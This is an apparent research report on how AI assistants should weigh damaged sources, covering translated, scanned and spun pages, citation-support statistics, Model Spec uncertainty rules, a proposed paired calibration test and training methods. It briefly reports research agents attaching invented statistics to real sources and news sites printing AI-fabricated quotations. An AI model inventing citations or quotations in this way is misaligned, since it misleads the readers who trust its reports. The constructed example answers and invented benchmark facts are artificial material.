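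The answer should therefore drop the quotation marks, even though the page has them. It could say the engineer told the council that a closure was possible. It should leave out "until winter", because changing "before" to "until" alters the meaning, and a paraphrase that kept the phrase would repeat the error.

An assistant can use a label such as "in translation" when it quotes someone who spoke another language. If a Russian minister speaks in Russian, for example, English readers know that the English words come from a translator. But the engineer spoke English, so readers get no warning that the English words aren't hers.

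An assistant may still quote a damaged page as evidence of what the page contains. For example, it can report that the page prints the cost as "$12,375 million".

Newsrooms apply the same standard to wording that software has invented. The technology site Ars Technica retracted an article containing quotations that an AI tool had made up. According to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*, Ars Technica's editor-in-chief wrote, "Direct quotations must always reflect what a source actually said." Back-translating a quotation is more innocent than inventing one, but the result doesn't meet that standard either.

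It is unclear how often assistants misquote the pages they cite. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) found some answers that quoted text missing from the cited page, but they left a systematic count to later work. Such a count would still miss quotations that had been translated back into their original language, because the translated wording does appear on the page.

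### A good answer and an over-hedged one

Suppose a user asks what the Marsh Street bridge repairs will cost and what the engineer said about them. The assistant finds only the round-trip version of the article, with a note that software translated it from Russian. In that version, the engineer is Dzhoan Uitlou, the road is March Street and the date is April 3, 2019. Both answers below are invented examples.

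> **A good answer.** The repairs will probably cost about $12.4 million. The only report I found is a machine translation from Russian, which prints the cost as "$12,375 million". I've read the comma as a decimal point, because $12.4 billion would be far too much for a local bridge. The page calls it the March Street bridge, but it appears to be the same one. In spring 2019, a local engineer told the council that the bridge might have to close. (Link to the page)

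> **An over-hedged answer.** I found a page that may relate to this bridge. However, it may be a machine translation, and machine translations can contain errors in names, numbers, dates and quotations. It seems to suggest that some repairs could be needed, possibly at considerable cost, but I can't verify this. Please consult official sources.

The good answer gives the cost and explains the one repair that matters. It leaves out the engineer's name, which the user didn't ask for, and says "spring", which covers both possible dates. It warns about particular details, so the user knows what to check.

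The over-hedged answer contains nothing false, but it is nearly useless. It makes the need for repairs sound doubtful, even though the page is about as good evidence for it as a clean copy would be. It also omits a cost the assistant could work out. Its general warning about names, numbers and dates would apply to any translated page.

If the assistant found the original article, it could give the exact cost, name the engineer and quote her directly, without mentioning the translation.

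### Faithful to the page, false to the original

Citation faithfulness is a useful standard that measures whether a cited page supports the claim attached to it. But a damaged page can support a false claim or fail to support a true one. The next table compares four claims with the translated page and the original article.

| Claim in the answer | Translated page supports it | Original supports it |
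|---|---|---|
| The bridge needs repairs | Yes | Yes |
| The repairs will cost $12,375 million | Yes | No |
| The repairs will cost $12.375 million | No | Yes |
| The repairs will take two years | No | No |

A checker that compared answers only with the cited page would reward an assistant for copying the wrong cost and penalise it for giving the right one. Correcting the error openly helps here too, because the checker can confirm that the page prints "$12,375 million", and the answer presents the correction as the assistant's own inference.

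An assistant should also cite the copy it read. If it has seen only the translation, linking to the original newspaper would wrongly imply that it had checked the original.

### How often citations support their claims

Citations often fail even the easier test of matching the page. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 130 research questions as deep research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write long reports with citations. A program extracted each claim and its link, checked whether the link worked, and downloaded the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the claim. The table shows eight of the models.

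| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

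A few working links to pages on the right subject are therefore weak evidence that the claims are right. GPT-5.4 had the best links of these models, but fewer than half of its citations passed the last check.

Onweller and colleagues also gave two of the models different limits on tool calls, such as searches and page downloads. The table shows the share of citations where the cited page supported the claim.

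| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Between the smallest and largest limits, the score fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Opus 4.6. The scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to information overload, meaning that a model with more pages to combine makes more mistakes about which page a claim came from.

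The scoring method probably makes the results look somewhat worse than they are. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including any that the model didn't mean to attribute to that page. It also checked each link separately, so if two pages each supported half of a sentence, both links could fail. Longer searches may well produce more such sentences, which would exaggerate the decline. But these faults seem unlikely to explain a fall from 79% to 17%.

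Broken links are much easier to fix. Rao and colleagues found that 5% to 18% of the web addresses cited by ten models and agents didn't open, and that 3% to 13% had probably never existed. They then gave three models a tool that tests addresses and looks for archived copies. Broken links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The tool can't tell whether a page supports a claim, let alone whether the page is an accurate copy.

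### Where the errors enter

A research agent can damage information after downloading a page. Many agents split the work between models. Searchers collect pages and extract or summarise passages, researchers write notes from these, and an orchestrator assembles the final report. Each handover is another step where copying errors can occur.

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) traced errors through three open systems on 20 research tasks. They used a language model to check sentences from each part of a system against that part's inputs. They counted a sentence as a mistake if the inputs didn't support it or if it lost the citations it needed.

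| Part of the system | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact snippets from one page | 3.8% | 6.4% | – |
| Searcher's summaries | 62.0% | 0.9% | 14.9% |
| Researcher's notes | 70.8% | 46.6% | 50.0% |
| Chapter writer | – | 61.6% | – |
| Orchestrator | 30.9% | 16.8% | 92.5% |

Text taken from a single page was much more accurate than text that combined several. AI-Q's summaries covered all the pages a search returned, while the other two systems summarised one page at a time. Differences between the models also matter. TrajectoryKit ran on a small model throughout, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source.

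In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports were traced to the orchestrator, even though the researcher made mistakes more often. This is partly because many of the researcher's notes never reached the report. The tracing method also works backwards from the report and stops at the first mistake it finds, so when both mishandle a claim, it counts only the orchestrator's mistake. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations, and the rest were claims that its inputs didn't support. The automatic labels matched human labels on 76% of 50 sentences, so they are approximate.

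Hirsch and colleagues then tried two changes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Replacing the researcher's notes with exact snippets raised the share of claims supported by their citations from 64.5% to 69.7%. Telling the orchestrator "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations" raised it to 69.6%. Each average has a standard error of 3 to 4 points, so the gains are promising but uncertain.

Exact snippets also preserve clues to errors on damaged pages, though the study didn't test such pages. A snippet that reads "$12,375 million" keeps the odd comma that reveals the error. If a researcher's note rounds this to "$12.4 billion", the orchestrator receives an ordinary figure without the clue to the right one. But snippets can leave out useful context, such as a translation notice at the top of the page, so the system should attach that notice to each snippet.

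The tracing method can't detect a damaged source, because it treats the inputs as correct and stops at a downloaded page without assigning an error to any part of the system. If every part passed on "$12,375 million" with its link, each would get a perfect score. The method can catch a claim that one part adds without support from its own inputs. Hirsch and colleagues describe a claim that a searcher made up and that the researcher and orchestrator then passed on faithfully, an error the method traces back to the searcher.

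### How much of each page the writer sees

Agents often shorten pages before the model reads them. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (Chaganti, 2026) tested how this affects citations by a 4-billion-parameter model that runs on a laptop. For each of 63 tasks, the model answered a research question with a short report with citations. It saw 400 to 1,500 characters of each source. In half the runs the sources came from a search, and in the rest they were papers that human researchers had cited on the same question.

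| Characters shown per source | Claims supported, search results | Claims supported, researchers' papers |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 45% | 37% |
| 800 | 55% | 51% |
| 1,200 | 57% | 52% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 58% |

The model cited sources more faithfully when it saw more of each one, and most of the gain came from the first extra 400 characters. A second automatic judge showed the same trend. The model always saw the beginning of a source, so the benefit may come partly from reading past the abstract. Better sources didn't raise the share of supported claims, because Chaganti compared each claim only with the page cited for it, and a model can summarise a poor page faithfully.

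Chaganti also tried repairing reports after the model wrote them. Deleting unsupported claims, rewriting them or changing their citations raised the share of supported claims from 44% to between 66% and 69%. But the reports then cited only 27% to 30% of the papers the human researchers had used, down from 39%. Stricter checking removed good material along with the bad, which is also the main risk of discarding damaged pages.

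Together with Onweller and colleagues' results, this suggests that an agent may do better to read fewer pages more fully. The evidence is tentative, because one study used a very small model and the other changed the number of tool calls rather than the number of pages. Damaged pages are another reason to read further, since a later paragraph may repeat a damaged figure correctly or give a total that exposes the error. An agent with a few searches left would probably gain more from looking for the original than from collecting more copies.

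### When discounting should become rejection

Some pages deserve no weight as evidence, even if their text is clean. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital rights group, reported in June 2026 that a site called News-USA Today had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The site, which is unrelated to the newspaper USA Today, promises reporting based on "verifiable sources and public documents". After EFF contacted the site, it published another article quoting a nonexistent EFF executive director.

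The problem here is that the source is unreliable. Discounting a page for damage assumes that an accurate original once existed, but these interviews never took place and there is no better copy to find. A site that invents experts would publish a quotation from EFF whatever EFF thought, so its quotations are no evidence of EFF's views, however many articles include them. An assistant shouldn't quote or cite the site, but it could use one of the site's stories as a reason to search for a real report and cite that instead.

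EFF's own post shows the opposite combination, a reliable source in a damaged copy. One text copy runs the first two invented names together as "Sarah ChenJavier Morales", so a program that split the list at its commas would count four people instead of five. The capital J in the middle of a word makes the error easy to repair.

An assistant shouldn't reject a source just because a search for someone it names finds nobody. In the constructed example, translation has mangled a real engineer's name into "Dzhoan Uitlou", and a search for that name would also find nobody. Many real people also have no presence online. An assistant should try other spellings and look for the person's employer before it concludes that a site invented someone. The case against News-USA Today is strong because the supposed employer denied that the people existed, and this happened repeatedly.

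How a publisher responds to an error is also evidence. In September 2025, EFF reported that the news site WinBuzzer had attributed invented quotations to two EFF staff members. WinBuzzer's founder admitted that the quotations were false, said that he used AI tools for research and citations, and apologised. Ars Technica retracted its article. News-USA Today responded with another false quotation. The admission and the retraction don't make those two publishers' other quotations certain, but they are reasons to check them rather than reject everything the publishers print.

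A well-known name or good prose can also make an unreliable page look trustworthy. Columbia Journalism Review reported that a journalism fellow at the publisher Mediahuis had included AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations in 15 of 53 posts. *I have a theory about AI fake news site The Editorial* describes a decently written, seemingly well-cited story that its writer believed but that was entirely false. An assistant that judged pages by fluency would rank that story above a truthful article in a bad translation.

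### What OpenAI's Model Spec asks

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The latest version, published on October 29, 2026, organises the guidance around five values, including honesty and transparency, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) explains this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. Another value, care, includes following professional norms and doing reliable work. An update in August had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits", according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026).

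OpenAI (2025) gave more specific rules in the version published a year earlier. Under these rules, models should fill gaps in their information from context or trusted external sources, and express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, with phrases such as "If my sources are correct". The rules also rank outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. The 2026 version drops much of the detailed style guidance, so the older rules show OpenAI's approach but not its current wording. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice.

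The ranking gives a rough way to decide between stating, flagging and omitting a doubtful detail, once each outcome has a score. Suppose a confident right answer scores 1, a hedged right answer 0.7, no answer 0, a hedged wrong answer −1 and a confident wrong answer −4. If the detail is right with probability *p*, the expected scores are

confident answer: *p* − 4(1 − *p*)

hedged answer: 0.7*p* − (1 − *p*)

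The hedged answer is better than silence when *p* is above about 0.59, and the confident answer is better than the hedged one when *p* is above about 0.91. In the earlier table, a figure from a clean copy was right with probability 0.95, so the assistant should state it without a warning. With a survival chance of 0.8, the probability was 0.76, so the assistant should give the figure with a warning. With a survival chance of 0.5, it was 0.48, so the assistant should leave the figure out or look further.

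These scores are invented, and the thresholds depend on them. If the penalty for a wrong answer is tripled, as it might be for a drug dose, the thresholds rise to about 0.81 and 0.97. The assistant should then omit the figure that has a 0.76 probability of being correct, and add a warning even to the figure from the clean copy. This fits the Spec's advice to be more careful when a mistake could do serious harm.

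Two examples in the 2025 version come close to damaged text. In one, a user shows the model a blurry photograph of a pill bottle, and the model should say that the label is unreadable and ask for the drug's name. Guessing that the pill is ibuprofen counts as a violation. In the other, glare hides part of a printed document, and the model should ask the user to move it. Both are good advice for cases where the model can see the damage and the user has the original, but often neither is true of a translated web page.

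The 2025 version also tells models to use round numbers when they are uncertain. That works when the possible error is small. If the only doubt is whether a cost is $12.375 million or $12.575 million, "between $12 million and $13 million" is safe. But if a damaged page turns $12.375 million into "$12,375 million", rounding that to "about $12 billion" keeps the thousandfold error and makes the figure look more cautious.

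The 2025 rules list outdated information and gaps in a model's knowledge as causes of uncertainty, but not errors in the copy of a source. The phrase "If my sources are correct" doesn't cover these errors well either, because it leads readers to doubt the author when the translation may be to blame. The rules also don't settle whether a model may correct a source silently, or whether a quotation that has been translated back should keep its quotation marks. The new examples may not help much with such hard cases, since Mowshowitz criticises many of them for having obvious answers.

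## How can a model's weighing of damaged sources be tested?

A good test would give a model clean and damaged copies of the same documents, ask the same questions about both, and check whether its confidence falls where its accuracy falls and nowhere else. Nobody seems to have published such a test for scanned, translated and spun pages, so the design below is a proposal that combines methods researchers have used for related problems.

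### A paired test

1. Invent a set of facts, such as what it will cost to repair a bridge in a town that doesn't exist.
2. Write a clean article from each set of facts. Make a known share of the figures wrong, say 5%, because real authors make mistakes too.
3. Damage copies of each article by scanning, PDF extraction, translation and spinning, each at several strengths.
4. Record what happened to every detail in every copy.
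5. Ask the model the same questions about the clean and damaged copies, in separate conversations, and ask how likely each answer is to be right.
6. Compare the answers from each damaged copy with those from its clean twin.
7. Run a final test with kinds of damage that nobody used while developing the model or its instructions.

Both copies cover the same subject and are tested with the same questions, so any consistent difference in the answers comes from the damage. A comparison of badly scanned web pages with unrelated clean ones would be harder to interpret, because badly scanned documents are often older and more obscure.

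The test should include separate questions about what the article said and what is true. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of a passage that names the previous holder of an office. Repeating that name correctly answers who held the office according to the passage, but not who holds it today. In the earlier arithmetic, a damaged figure matched the article 80% of the time and the truth 76%. A model that gives the same confidence for both does not account for the chance that the article itself was wrong.

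### Facts the model can't already know

As in tests of OCR, answers that a model gives from memory would hide the effect of damage to its sources. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Leakage-Free Benchmarks for Robust RAG Evaluation*, found that GPT-5 could answer 50%, 63% and 75% of the questions in three standard benchmarks without seeing any documents. They replaced the people, places and other entities with new ones of the same type. They put each new question to a model three times without the documents, and rejected the question if any response contained the right answer. GPT-5's scores without documents fell to 1%, 11% and 14%. Asking a language model to write new questions about unfamiliar facts worked less well, leaving 19% to 39% answerable without documents.

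It also helps to decide the facts before anyone writes the text. *Ground Truth First* (2026) describes software for testing AI agents' memory that first generates a timeline of facts about a fictional user, so the answer key doesn't depend on someone reading the finished text correctly.

Invented facts still have to be realistic. If bridges in the test cost random amounts, a model can't use its knowledge of real bridges to see that "$12,375 million" is wrong, and the test would miss a skill that matters on real pages. Writing realistic documents is difficult, as Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) report in *FictionalQA*, which presents a dataset of web-like documents about invented events. A test could use very recent real events instead, but those questions are no longer useful once newer models have trained on the news.

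### Recording the damage

The record should show whether each detail survived and, if not, whether a reader could work it out from the page or from general knowledge. For the constructed bridge article from the first section, it might look like this:

| Detail in the original | After translation through Russian and back | After spinning |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge needs repairs | Intact | Intact |
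| $12.375 million | Changed, recoverable from what bridges usually cost | Intact |
| 4 March 2019 | Changed, not recoverable | Month changed to "Walk", recoverable |
| Whitlow | Changed, not reliably recoverable | Intact |
| The engineer's exact words | Changed, not recoverable | Changed, not recoverable |

With this record, researchers could score a model separately on recoverable and unrecoverable details. The model should get most of the recoverable ones right and express doubt about the others.

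Software can add simulated scanning errors to a text at an exact rate. In *Which papyrus HTR is good enough?*, Repushko and Chepel (2026) studied how accurately software must read handwriting on ancient Greek papyri to be useful. They damaged the texts of published papyri at character error rates from 1% to 50%. Their program logged every edit, recorded its random seeds so that others could reproduce the damage, and checked that no edit cancelled out another.

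Translation has no such setting. The number of round trips into another language and back is a poor substitute, because the first trip can do nearly all the damage. Measuring the share of details that changed would work for every type of damage and allow a fair comparison between a bad scan and a bad translation.

### Held-back damage and second-language writers

A model can learn the quirks of one translation system without learning to weigh damaged text in general. The final test therefore needs damage that is very different from what the model saw during development. *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness* (2021) makes this point about image recognition, where researchers had left the exact test distortions out of training but kept similar-looking ones. Testing on translations through Bulgarian after developing a model on translations through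 Russian would probably have the same weakness. It would be better to reserve a whole kind of damage, such as spinning, and a separate translation system for the final test.

The test also needs clean articles by people who write in English as a second language. These writers would work from the same fact sheets as the others, and an editor would check every detail for accuracy but leave the style alone. If a model gives less weight to these articles than to the others, it is penalising the style.

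Software could imitate second-language writing more cheaply, but it might also change a fact. *Individual and Combined Effects of Synthetic ESL-Style and Typographical Variation* (2026) tested imitated second-language English and typing errors, separately and together, and warns that such studies must show that the changes don't alter the task. The combined effect often differed from the sum of the separate effects, so the paired test should also include scanned copies of the second-language articles.

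### What to measure

| Measure | How to calculate it | A good result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on gist | Share of questions about the main points answered correctly | Nearly the same for both copies |
| Accuracy on specifics | Share of names, numbers and dates given correctly | Close to the clean score for recoverable details |
| Expected calibration error | Average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right | Near 0 |
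| Brier score | Average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome | As low as possible on clean and damaged text |
| Selective discounting | Fall in confidence from clean to damaged text, beside the fall in accuracy | The two falls match, and confidence on clean text stays high |
| Altered quotations | Share of the answer's quotations that differ from the speaker's words | Near 0, while still quoting from clean pages |
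| False alarms | Share of clean pages where the answer warns of damage or omits a correct detail | Near 0, and equal for both groups of writers |

The test should require the model to give a probability, because when it only chooses between two answers, as in the 500-scenario benchmark, its choice can stay the same even if its confidence falls a lot.

Researchers also have to count the questions a model declines to answer. Suppose one model answers all 100 questions about damaged figures and gets 24 wrong, while another answers only 50 of them and gets 12 wrong. Both get 24% of their answers wrong, so the second is no better at telling good figures from bad ones, even though it makes half as many errors per question asked. Huang recommends reporting the share of questions answered, the error rate among those answers and the error rate over all questions.

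### Calibration and the Brier score

To calculate the expected calibration error, researchers sort answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 0.9 to 1. In each bin they take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then average the gaps:

calibration error = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

If a model says 0.95 for a hundred damaged figures and 76 are right, the gap is 0.19.

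*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out that a model can get a perfect score of zero on this measure by always stating its overall accuracy, even though this gives right and wrong answers the same confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) note in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* that the score also depends on the choice of bins.

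The Brier score compares each answer's confidence with its own outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower is better, and a model gets its best average score by stating the true probability. Take the damaged figures from the earlier example, which are right 76% of the time. A model that states 0.95 for each of them scores

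0.76 × (0.95 − 1)² + 0.24 × (0.95 − 0)² ≈ 0.219

If it states 0.76, the average falls to about 0.182. On clean figures, which are right 95% of the time, it scores about 0.084 if it states 0.76 and about 0.048 if it states 0.95. The next table compares four ways of answering on a test with equal numbers of clean and damaged figures.

| Stated confidence | Brier, clean | Brier, damaged | Brier, all | Calibration error, all |
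|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.95 | 0.048 | 0.219 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Always 0.76 | 0.084 | 0.182 | 0.133 | 0.095 |
| Always 0.855 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.124 | 0 |
| 0.95 for clean, 0.76 for damaged | 0.048 | 0.182 | 0.115 | 0 |

The test needs both damaged and clean text to show that the model that discounts only damaged text is better. With only damaged text, it would score the same as the model that always gives a probability of 0.76, and with only clean text, the same as the model that always gives 0.95. Even with both, the calibration error doesn't distinguish it from a model that always gives 0.855, but the Brier score does.

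For a group of figures that are right with frequency *p*, a model that always states *c* has an average Brier score of

*p*(1 − *p*) + (*c* − *p*)²

The first term depends only on how often the figures are right, and the second is the penalty for stating the wrong confidence. Always trusting and always doubting both score 0.133 because each states a confidence that is off by 0.19 on half of the figures.

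The first term also makes comparing raw scores between groups misleading. *Localized Calibrated Uncertainty in Code Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a rainforest, where a forecaster who predicts a 95% chance of rain every day gets a good score without any skill. Clean figures are similarly easy, so researchers should compare each score with the score a model would get by always giving the group's average accuracy as its confidence.

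A model can beat 0.182 on the damaged figures if it can tell which ones are intact. A model that could always tell would assign a probability of 0.95 to the intact figures and almost 0 to the rest, and would score about 0.04. The Brier score therefore improves when a model detects an impossible decimal point, as well as when it lowers its confidence in bad copies in general.

Developers rarely publish calibration results. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in reports on nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They also distinguish a model's stated confidence from the probabilities it computes for its words and from behaviour such as hedging, and these can disagree. The paired test should record hedging as well as stated confidence figures, because users of an assistant normally see only its wording.

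### What existing tools cover

OCR benchmarks measure how many more questions a model gets wrong when its sources are damaged, but they generally don't measure whether its confidence also falls. Two other tools come closer to testing how models handle doubtful evidence.

*ConflictScore* (Liu, Halfaker and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to measure whether an answer acknowledges disagreement among its sources. Software splits the answer into claims and, for each claim, labels every document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant. One score is the share of claims that have documents on both sides. The other is the number of contradicting documents divided by the number that take either side, averaged over the claims. Lower scores are better. When Gemini 3.5 Flash did the labelling, the method correctly detected whether there was a conflict in 93% of 2,293 test cases.

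The method treats all documents as equally reliable, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. Suppose an assistant finds the original bridge article and two bad translations in which a misplaced comma makes the cost "$12,375 million". The right cost has one document for it and two against, so its second score is 0.67, while the wrong cost gets a better 0.33. An answer that treats the error as a real disagreement and gives both figures as competing reports can score a perfect 0, because a document that backs only part of a claim still counts as support.

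Liu and colleagues tried adding a judgement of reliability. When they showed OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b the conflicts in its sources and let it answer again, its accuracy on a test of common misconceptions rose from 82.60% to 85.03%. When they also had a model first rate the documents' trustworthiness, accuracy rose only to 85.19%. The trial was small and preliminary and used ordinary web pages, so it is weak evidence about damaged ones.

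OpenAI's Model Spec Evals test whether models follow the company's Model Spec, including its rules on honesty and uncertainty. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes 596 prompts that cover 225 parts of the Spec, each with a short rubric explaining what a compliant response would do. GPT-5 Thinking grades each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and the response passes if the median is 6 or 7. Pass rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, with GPT-5.4 Thinking at 87%.

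The set has fewer than three prompts for each part of OpenAI's Spec, too few to show how confidence changes with the type and strength of damage. Guo and Wolfe call it a low-resolution view. It covers only text, mostly in simple everyday situations, and leaves out agentic tasks such as searching the web over many steps. The prompts date from March 2026, before OpenAI changed the Spec in August and October.

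For each prompt, the researchers wrote sample responses, had people label them as compliant or not, and checked that the rubric led to the same verdicts. This check would also be useful in the paired test, for a rubric used to judge whether an assistant has openly corrected a damaged figure.

### Weaknesses of model judges

Software can check most names, numbers and dates against the record of facts, with a rule that allows rounding, such as "$12.4 million" for $12.375 million. It can also compare quotations with the original word for word. Gist and hedging are harder to check, so researchers would probably use a language model to judge them.

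Language models used as judges sometimes ignore the reference answer they are told to grade against. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced correct reference answers with wrong ones and told judges to grade responses against them. GPT-4o's grading accuracy on science questions fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the new reference was a random answer of the same type. Judges had almost no trouble when the replacement matched their existing beliefs, so the cause seems to be a conflict between the reference and those beliefs. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points on any of the four datasets.

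This is a reason to invent a bridge for the paired test instead of changing the cost of a famous one, because a judge has no prior belief about a bridge that doesn't exist.

Damaged wording can also make a model less reliable as a judge. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026), this happened when a model graded student answers containing OCR or typing errors, and swapped synonyms did the most harm. An assistant that repeats phrases from a spun page, where synonyms have replaced the original words, could therefore lose marks for a correct answer.

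Even a judge that makes the same errors on both kinds of text will understate the effect of damage. Suppose it accepts 95% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. True accuracies of 95% on clean text and 76% on damaged text would appear as about 91% and 75%, so a gap of 19 points would shrink to 16. Researchers can correct for this if they know the judge's error rates:

true accuracy = (observed accuracy − false positive rate) ÷ (true positive rate − false positive rate)

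*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) develops a more elaborate correction that allows a judge's performance to vary between parts of a test. People would have to grade a sample of clean and damaged cases to find the judge's error rates on each.

An LLM judge that gives the same grades every time isn't necessarily right. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of human rights cases, the LLM judges were consistent, but their scores had correlations of only 0.16 to 0.33 with the average human score. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) summarises earlier work that found judges also tend to favour their own text. In Model Spec Evals, GPT-5 Thinking was the grader and also received the highest pass rate. That doesn't prove bias, but adding a judge from another developer would be an easy way to check.

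### Does artificial damage behave like real damage?

Artificial damage is convenient because researchers know exactly what changed, but it can be harsher than real damage. Repushko and Chepel compared real output from their handwriting recogniser on 373 papyri with artificial copies that had the same number of errors. A simple program sorted the texts by document type. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored 0.86 with clean text, 0.82 with the real output and 0.50 with the artificial copies. Among papyri with error rates of 20% to 50%, it kept 93% of its clean-text score on the real output and 34% on the artificial copies.

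The researchers believe the difference arises because real errors come in runs. Three-quarters of the real errors were next to another error, which left longer stretches of intact text between them, while the artificial errors were all separate. The study covers one recogniser, which they built, and small programs that look for letter patterns. A large language model might be less sensitive to scattered errors.

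Errors that come in runs would hit fewer specific details on a page, but a run that hits a surname could destroy it, whereas a single wrong letter would leave enough for a reader to repair it. A test with evenly scattered errors may therefore exaggerate the damage to gist and understate how hard damaged names are to repair. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) reports that real OCR errors concentrate in short tokens. Many prices and dates are short, so evenly scattered errors may also hit them less often than real OCR errors do.

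Artificial material can also be too easy to read. In *DohaScript* (2026), an OCR system had a character error rate of 6.5% on computer-generated Hindi handwriting and 13.8% on real handwriting of the same verses.

The best compromise is probably to apply real damage to invented documents. Researchers could print the documents, photocopy them badly and scan them, and run other copies through translation services and spinning tools. They would still know the original text, and they could reserve artificial letter errors for experiments that need an exact error rate. Real damage matters most in the final test. When Repushko and Chepel trained their programs on artificially damaged text, the programs improved on similar artificial text but not on real output.

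Even real damage would differ from damage on the web in that the test assigns it at random. On the web, spinning is a reason to distrust the publisher, but in the test the spun articles would have the same authors as the clean ones, so a model that rightly distrusts spun pages would seem too cautious. To avoid this, researchers could tell the model that the damage was assigned at random, or they could make the facts in spun articles wrong more often. The second option would be closer to real use, but the researchers would have to guess the error rate.

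## How could a model be trained to weigh damaged sources well?

Developers could train a model on clean and damaged copies of the same pages and reward it for stating how likely each detail is to be right. No published experiment seems to have done this with scanned, translated or spun text. The closest work trains models to state realistic confidence when given false, irrelevant or incomplete passages.

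### Early training for accuracy

Earlier training methods aimed only at right answers. Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024) introduced one such method, RAAT, in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*. They gave the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 a passage containing the answer, either alone or with an extra passage that was irrelevant, related but unhelpful, or false. At each step, they calculated how badly the model did on all four versions and trained it mainly on the one it handled worst.

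When a false passage was present, the trained model gave exactly the right answer 82.1% of the time. The same model scored 65.4% when trained only on helpful passages and 79.2% when trained equally on all four versions.

Fang and colleagues made false passages by replacing the answer in a correct passage with a wrong one, much as a bad translation might change a name. But the model always had a correct passage too, so it never had to learn when to express doubt. The researchers didn't measure its confidence.

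### NOVA

In *NOVA*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested how well models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. Four open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions from three retrieved Wikipedia passages and gave a confidence level with each answer. Their average calibration error was between 0.41 and 0.58, depending on the model and the search method.

The researchers then controlled which passages the models saw. When Llama 3.1 had only a passage with the right answer, its error averaged 0.09. Adding two passages that supported wrong answers raised this to between 0.45 and 0.53, depending on their order, while the confidence of the models tested stayed about the same. Adding two irrelevant passages raised Llama's error to only 0.16 but made the models more confident.

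NOVA trains models to follow three rules:

1. If the passages contradict one another, answer from memory, with the confidence that memory justifies.
2. If some passages are irrelevant, give the same answer and confidence as if they weren't there.
3. If no passage helps, answer from memory.

To build the training data, the researchers had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write false, unhelpful and irrelevant passages for questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require several facts. They arranged these in groups that were contradictory, consistent or useless. The model they were training then wrote several responses to each question. In each response, it judged every passage and the group as a whole, answered the question, and stated its confidence.

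The researchers kept only responses in the right format that judged the passages correctly and applied the right rule. From these, they chose the response with the lowest Brier score for each question. After they balanced the three kinds of group, about 2,000 examples remained for fine-tuning.

In the next table, the ranking score is the chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5.

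| Model | Calibration error, before and after | Ranking score, before and after | Change in accuracy, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.411 → 0.266 | 0.605 → 0.751 | about −5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.366 → 0.264 | 0.730 → 0.768 | +1.2 |
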